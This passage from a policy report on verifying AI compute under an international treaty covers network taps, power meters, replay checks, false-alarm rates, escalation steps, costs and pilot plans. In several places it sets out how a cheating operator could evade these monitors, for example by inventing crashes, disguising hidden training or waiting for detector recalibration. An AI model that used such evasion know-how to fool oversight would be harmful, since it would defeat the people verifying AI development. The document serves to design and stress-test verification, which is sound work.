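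A related trick is to build a large model whose answers a much smaller one can predict. The Prover runs the small model but declares the computing time that the large one would have needed. Baker and colleagues would require the replay to reproduce the large model's activations as well as its answers. The Prover would have to commit to the activations when it generates each answer, because otherwise it could calculate them later, only for the answers that the Verifier challenged.

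Overstated chip failures are easy to check, because a broken chip should draw little power and handle no traffic. Failed jobs are harder to check, because when a machine breaks down during training, the run usually loses all its work since the last checkpoint, and there is no later checkpoint to replay. Suppose a run on 60,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every hour. An average crash then loses half an hour of work, or 30,000 chip-hours. The Prover could explain away the entire 1.44 million chip-hours by inventing 48 crashes in the month.

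Storage taps would limit each claim to the time since the last hashed checkpoint. The Verifier could also compare the crash rate with rates at similar sites, but this comparison would be weak if the Prover used chips that nobody else had. The Prover might also cause real crashes and use the time before restarting for secret work.

### How many alarms would be false

An alarm may have an innocent cause. Kimpson compares an alarm from a power monitor to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation. Kimpson's monitor gave similar scores to hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work, so a high score did not mean training was more likely. It also flagged a run that discarded every update and so never trained a model.

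Software designed to recognise training can also mislabel an honest Prover's inference as training. Kimpson tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software on new recordings. One labelled all the prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but completely missed a training job that shared the chip with inference.

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Take the search for a training rhythm by Kimpson and colleagues, with its 96% detection rate for undisguised runs and its 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose the Verifier applies this test to 10,000 five-minute periods, about 35 days at one site, and ten of them contain hidden training. It would catch nine or ten of those and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of the alarms would be genuine. (The illustrative site declares 60% of its time as training, so the Verifier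 would have to meter the inference racks separately to avoid detecting the declared runs.)

Testing a whole day at a time gives much better results. The method detected 87% of hidden training under the strongest disguise while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest runs. If ten out of 10,000 days contained hidden training, the Verifier would catch about nine of them and raise about ten false alarms, so nearly half the alarms would be genuine. If only one day in 10,000 contained hidden training, only 8% of alarms would be genuine. Each alarm is therefore less likely to be genuine if the method succeeds in deterring Provers from cheating.

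A second test can restore confidence in an alarm. Suppose it catches 90% of violations, wrongly flags 1% of honest work, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the first test. If one day in 1,000 contains hidden training, the chance of a real violation rises from 47% when only the first test has been run and raises an alarm to almost 99% when both tests raise one on the same day.

### What happens after a mismatch

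Baker and colleagues describe a range of increasingly intrusive responses to ambiguous evidence. Applied to a failed replay, they might work as follows:

1. The parties repeat the test on other machines in the cluster. If it now passes, the cluster probably made the mistake. If it fails again, the cause could still be a fault during the original job.
2. The Verifier asks for an explanation and the relevant logs, such as hardware errors and software changes. Baker and colleagues point out that arms-control agreements have used permanent consultative commissions for such questions.
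3. The Verifier opens more records from the same racks, job and period. If 10% of those records were false, 30 more checks would have a 96% chance of finding another one. A single random fault would probably produce no more mismatches.
4. Inspectors examine the taps, meters and servers, and may recount the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it re-establishes the inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive.
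5. If the cause is still unclear, the parties' governments decide what to do. They could allow the cluster to release more than a yes or no, let people read the records, or pause some of the chips.

The Prover can open more records only if it still has them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could delete data after perhaps a few days to protect customers' privacy, especially if no discrepancies have appeared, but that would be too soon for a monthly account. Keeping the data until the parties have closed the account would be safer for verification, though customers with very sensitive data might object.

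Baker and colleagues warn that disclosing even a few kilobytes could reveal algorithms or small amounts of private data, and they would let the Prover's own employees inspect the records before anyone from the Verifier. A pause protects secrets better but can be expensive. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, stopping the whole site would cost $4.8 million a day, and stopping 2,000 accelerators would cost $96,000 a day.

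### Excusing a violation or punishing a fault

A cheating Prover has an incentive to blame a mismatch on faulty hardware. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, that found rates of up to about 1 and 30 temporary memory errors per billion device-hours. Even at the higher rate, the site's 72 million chip-hours a month would produce only about two errors. The studies are old, and an accelerator contains many memory chips, so the real number could be much higher. The parties should measure the error rate before the agreement starts, because afterwards the Prover would benefit from exaggerating it.

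They should also keep a count of unexplained mismatches. Suppose honest faults cause an average of 0.3 failed checks a month. Three or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of months, so a Prover with three would need to explain them even if each looked innocent by itself. To deter a Prover from hiding a large violation in many ambiguous ones, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties that apply only with some probability. But honest Provers would then sometimes be penalised for genuine faults.

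Treating every fault as a violation would be worse. If 40 sites each had one unexplained fault a year, the parties would face an accusation about every nine days. Honest states might leave the agreement, or inspectors might start ignoring alarms. A hostile Verifier could also use false alarms to keep a rival's data centre switched off. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This makes such abuse harder, but a Prover's ally could then block action against a real violation.

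### Weaknesses that the layers share

Because every verification tool is imperfect, Harack and colleagues recommend combining tools that make up for one another's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues count taps and sensors among six "largely independent" layers.

Suppose taps and sensors each miss 10% of violations. If they fail independently, only 1% of violations get past both. But if half of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats both, about 5.3% get past. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce this figure.

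Taps and sensors share several weaknesses. Both probably need the airgapped cluster to analyse their records, and the same inspectors might install and seal both kinds of device. The power estimate also depends on replay. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared computation ran, and say that a power meter alone cannot confirm this. If the Prover corrupted the cluster, the cluster could pass a false job and also give the Verifier a wrong estimate of the energy the job needed.

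Different detection programs can share weaknesses too. Kimpson's monitor measures 25 features of the electric current, adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's, so a disguise that left these features unchanged might evade both systems. Rahman and Tajdari's software made no errors on new, undisguised work when its training data included the same GPU model, but was less reliable on GPU models missing from that data. When a site installs a new type of chip, the Verifier may have to recalibrate its detection software, energy estimates and utilisation assumptions all at once, and a Prover might wait until then to cheat.

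Using separate inspection teams for the taps and meters, and devices from different suppliers, would remove some of the common causes. Internal taps can back up edge taps, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, but if both use the same circuits, one design flaw could affect both.

Human sources are less likely to fail for the same reasons as devices. Baker and colleagues' other layers include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A technician may not know about a secret training run, but could know that racks listed under maintenance were working normally. To protect such people, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover regularly send a range of employees to a building secured by the Verifier, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. Interviews only help if employees are willing to talk, and a state could choose a small, loyal team for the secret work.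 It would still have to hide the real use of 2,000 accelerators from everyone who repaired them, paid for their electricity or wondered why they were unavailable.

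## Cost, installation time and what has been demonstrated

Inspectors could start interviewing technicians and counting racks almost immediately, but they could not yet install most of the equipment that off-chip verification needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it is labour-intensive and not continuous. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits from Brundage and colleagues, who consider the top level not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, and two rival states would need something close to it.

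### How far each part has got

Some parts are already used in demanding settings. Cankaya's *Research Note* on network taps (April 2026) lists several commercial devices, including a network card from the German company Infodas that is approved for German, EU and NATO material classified as secret. In the table, a "commercial part" is one that buyers can order today, whether or not it would withstand an attack by a state.

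| Part | Furthest stage reached | Still only a design | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge taps | Commercial parts, and a software simulation of the gateway | The complete gateway | Cankaya and colleagues, 2026 |
| Internal taps | Commercial splitters | Random sampling of a pod's links, and taps on copper cables | Cankaya, April 2026 |
| Analog sensors | Commercial meters, and laboratory tests on single chips | An energy balance for a whole site | Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026; Kimpson, 2026 |
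| Tamper protection | Commercial seals and small certified enclosures | Enclosures for large groups of accelerators | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |
| Airgapped cluster | Design only | The whole cluster | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| Inference replay | Laboratory tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters | Replay of a real service's traffic against hashes from a tap | Karvonen and colleagues, 2025 |
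| Training replay | Laboratory tests on models with up to a billion parameters | Checks on a frontier training run | Choi and colleagues, 2023 |

None of these components has a working prototype that two parties who distrust each other could use. Replay is the most developed because researchers can test it with software and a few rented chips. The cluster is the most worrying component because the taps, the meters and the replay all depend on it.

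### What the estimates include

Harack and colleagues estimate that the off-chip devices alone would take at least "several months", and that a complete scheme for regulating data-centre computing, including the neutral data centre, would take a "few years". Some equipment would take longer than several months. Taps for copper cables need at least a year of preparation, and Cankaya warns that optical switches may be in short supply. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of the network hardware open.

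Cankaya gives the most detailed costs, but they are mainly for parts. For the edge of a site with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya multiplies about 600 gigabits a second of customer traffic by 100 to allow for everything else. Handling this would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. Colossus 1, a site of that size, cost about $9.3 billion.

The next table applies the published percentages to a site at that price. The last row uses MIRI's earlier estimate for shielding, filters and jammers.

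| Parts | Share of the site's cost | Cost for a $9.3 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| Edge taps | 0.01% | $0.9 million |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3% to 0.5% | $28 million to $47 million |
| Taps on the optical compute network | 0.2% to 1.5% | $19 million to $140 million |
| Defences against leaks around the racks | 0.1% to 0.5% | $9 million to $47 million |

Together these parts cost $57 million to $233 million, or 0.6% to 2.5% of the price of the site. That excludes power meters and the airgapped cluster. Three racks for the cluster would add about $12 million at $4 million each. Cankaya wants taps to cost less than 5% as much as the computing they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. The percentages are rough, partly because Cankaya compares the taps with the upfront cost in some places and with the total cost of ownership in others.

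Installation, staff and security testing are harder to price, and the figures here are only illustrative. The site would have about 780 pods with 256 outgoing links each, so technicians would need to fit roughly 200,000 splitters. At 15 minutes per splitter, that would take one person about 25 years, not counting the time of observers from the other side. Fifty inspectors and guards at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year. Security testing has no comparable estimate, because its cost depends on how many devices the parties dismantle and how long they pay skilled people to attack the rest.

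Lost performance could easily cost more than the parts. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the site's computing is worth $3.5 billion a year, so a 1% slowdown would cost $35 million a year. Cankaya estimates that one pod can earn about $100,000 a day serving customers, so if the edge taps failed and cut off every pod for an hour, the operator would lose about $3.3 million, nearly four times the price of the taps. Spare taps are therefore worth buying, even though they give an attacker more devices to attack.

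Replay can also become expensive if the Verifier cannot use the Prover's type of chip. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip, and would be practical only at very small scales. At that rate, it might be affordable to replay a few hundred short customer requests, but not long segments of a training run.

### Millions of devices, or one for each rack

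If a small margin of error required a device for every accelerator, as Baker and colleagues think it might, the parties would have to make and install millions of them. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each rack held 72 of them, there would be about 280,000 racks. (Many racks hold fewer, so the real number is higher.)

If 1,000 teams each installed 20 devices a day, they would need almost three years to fit one to every chip, but two weeks to fit one to every rack. At $1,000 per device, the devices would cost $20 billion for the chips and $280 million for the racks. Actual prices will differ, but the 72-fold gap in cost will remain unless the devices for single chips are much cheaper than those for racks. A simple current sensor might be much cheaper, but a tap that has to keep up with a chip's fastest connections would probably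 cost more.

With one device per rack, the Verifier cannot see the traffic between the rack's 72 chips or tell which of them used the electricity. In the earlier example, the error for one rack was about equal to the power draw of four chips, so four chips that the Prover had declared idle could run a secret job without being detected from the rack's power reading. A meter on each chip would show that they were busy.

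This loss may be acceptable for a treaty that limits only very large training runs. Four chips in every rack would be 5.6% of the site's chips, so the Prover would need to use this trick in most racks to exceed the illustrative limit of 3.2%. The Verifier could also move a small stock of chip-level sensors between randomly chosen racks, which would require more inspectors and interruptions but far fewer devices.

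### Who is building and paying for it

The known grants are small for the work required. Baker and colleagues report that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $4.1 million in 2024 for research on FlexHEG, the secure devices that would sit beside accelerators. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, only some of which are for verification. Even at the upper figure, the two sums total 0.15% of the price of Colossus 1.

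The same few groups do much of the work. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the edge gateway, include a member of the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab. Another Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, published both Harack and colleagues' report and Ilhan and colleagues' survey of chip verification. MIRI has contributed system designs and the study of leaks around the racks. Cankaya credits engineers at Amodo Design with technical advice on taps and says they have begun their own research. Jonathan Happel's TamperSec works on protecting AI hardware from physical tampering, and Cankaya and colleagues cite it for tamper-proof enclosures around accelerators.

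About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits met in Berkeley for a workshop that the Future of Life Institute initiated. According to Cankaya, they mostly agreed on what a first working system should contain, and interest grew in small demonstrations built from off-the-shelf parts. They also thought the field lacked people and money, and found essentially no community in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. The lack of such a community could delay an agreement as much as any engineering problem, because Chinese specialists would have to vet the equipment before China could trust it.

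### A sensible order of pilots

Baker and colleagues recommend development and pilots first, then attacks by world-class specialists, then manufacture, because organisations have little time to spare for the later steps. Less expensive attacks can start much earlier. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. **One server and one tap.** Engineers build the small demonstration that Cankaya and colleagues called for, at roughly the cost of a small engineering team for a few months. Programmable network cards would make the experiments easier, while FPGAs offer better security. The next step is justified if the gateway keeps up with the traffic, both parties compute the same hashes and honest answers pass replay at a known rate.
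2. **Attacks on the bench.** One team plays a cheating Prover and tries to send data out, while another plays a Verifier trying to steal it. Cankaya's rough estimate is that about 100 bits a second could escape through well-controlled edge taps. Cankaya and colleagues' worst case for small variations in model outputs is 40 megabits a second, 400,000 times as much. The pilot should continue only if the measured leak is small enough for the rule in question.
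3. **One working pod.** Engineers add taps and meters to a pod that serves real customers. Cankaya also suggests starting with inference. To justify going further, the taps should fail no more often than the network they are attached to, and false alarms should be rare enough for people to investigate each one.
4. **Hidden jobs.** Testers secretly run undeclared work on several pods, including jobs as small as the detection target. If the Verifier catches all of 59 randomly chosen jobs, it can be 95% confident of catching at least 95% of jobs like them. It also has to get through many honest periods without accusing anyone.
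5. **A working site under hostile testing.** Baker and colleagues suggest intelligence agencies, or an international competition run by the US standards agency NIST. The prizes would have to be large, since companies rarely offer more than $100,000 even for critical hardware flaws. Mass production makes sense once the testers' remaining attacks are ones that the parties can detect or repair.

The hidden-jobs test should be run without waiting for a perfect gateway, because a better gateway will not help if the energy estimates are too uncertain to reveal a job that never sends out its results.

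### Who wants it

Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and US Vice President JD Vance both described the problem that verification is meant to solve, though neither was asking for taps in data centres. At Davos in January 2025, Ding warned about disorderly competition between countries. In a May 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might carry on.

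Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The US and China agreed later that month to hold talks on AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Embedded evaluators could help test monitoring equipment, and the talks could lead to an agreement that requires such equipment, but neither step amounts to adopting off-chip verification.

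Researchers' treaty proposals are also divided, with four of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* including off-chip methods. Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much a tested system would change leaders' minds. Some thought it would answer the main argument for racing, that a rival would cheat. Others thought governments expected more benefit than harm from moving fast. Harack and colleagues describe a precedent that supports the first view. They say new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. But both governments already wanted to negotiate.

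### Secrets, power and time

Armies and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to refuse verification. Harack and colleagues assume that both will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They suggest building AI sites away from sensitive military equipment, delaying checks until the information they would expose is less sensitive, and studying containerised data centres that could be moved to undisclosed locations after inspection. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let its technical body adapt the checks to a site's importance for national security.

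A Prover that wanted to cheat would put a forbidden run wherever the checks were lightest or latest, so exempt sites should together have too few accelerators to complete one. At ordinary sites, hashes and the sealed cluster protect model weights well, but they protect short secrets, such as encryption keys, less well. Criminals might also steal the Prover's own archive of customer conversations, even if the Verifier never sees it.

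Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate information and power, which is one reason to limit it to large-scale computing and to require several parties to approve enforcement. The edge gateway needs particular care because it handles every packet, and anyone who gained control of it might be able to cut off the site. In a treaty between rivals, each side can refuse to let the cluster run a program that searches for political opponents. If a government used the same equipment on its own companies, there would be no rival to block such a program, so courts or an independent regulator would have to do it.

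The remaining objection is that the equipment will come too late. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification (March 2026) replies that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately, while other methods still need research. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need little new technology. Where these measures were not enough, the draft treaty would require owners to switch the chips off. Inspectors can check that a chip is off far more easily than they can check what a running chip is computing.

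A shutdown would work as a stopgap, but states might refuse to sign a treaty that required a long one. If they waited for an agreement before developing the devices, and development took six months, switching off a site with 200,000 accelerators for that time would cost about $1.7 billion at $2 per accelerator-hour. That is more than 100 times the two research grants combined.
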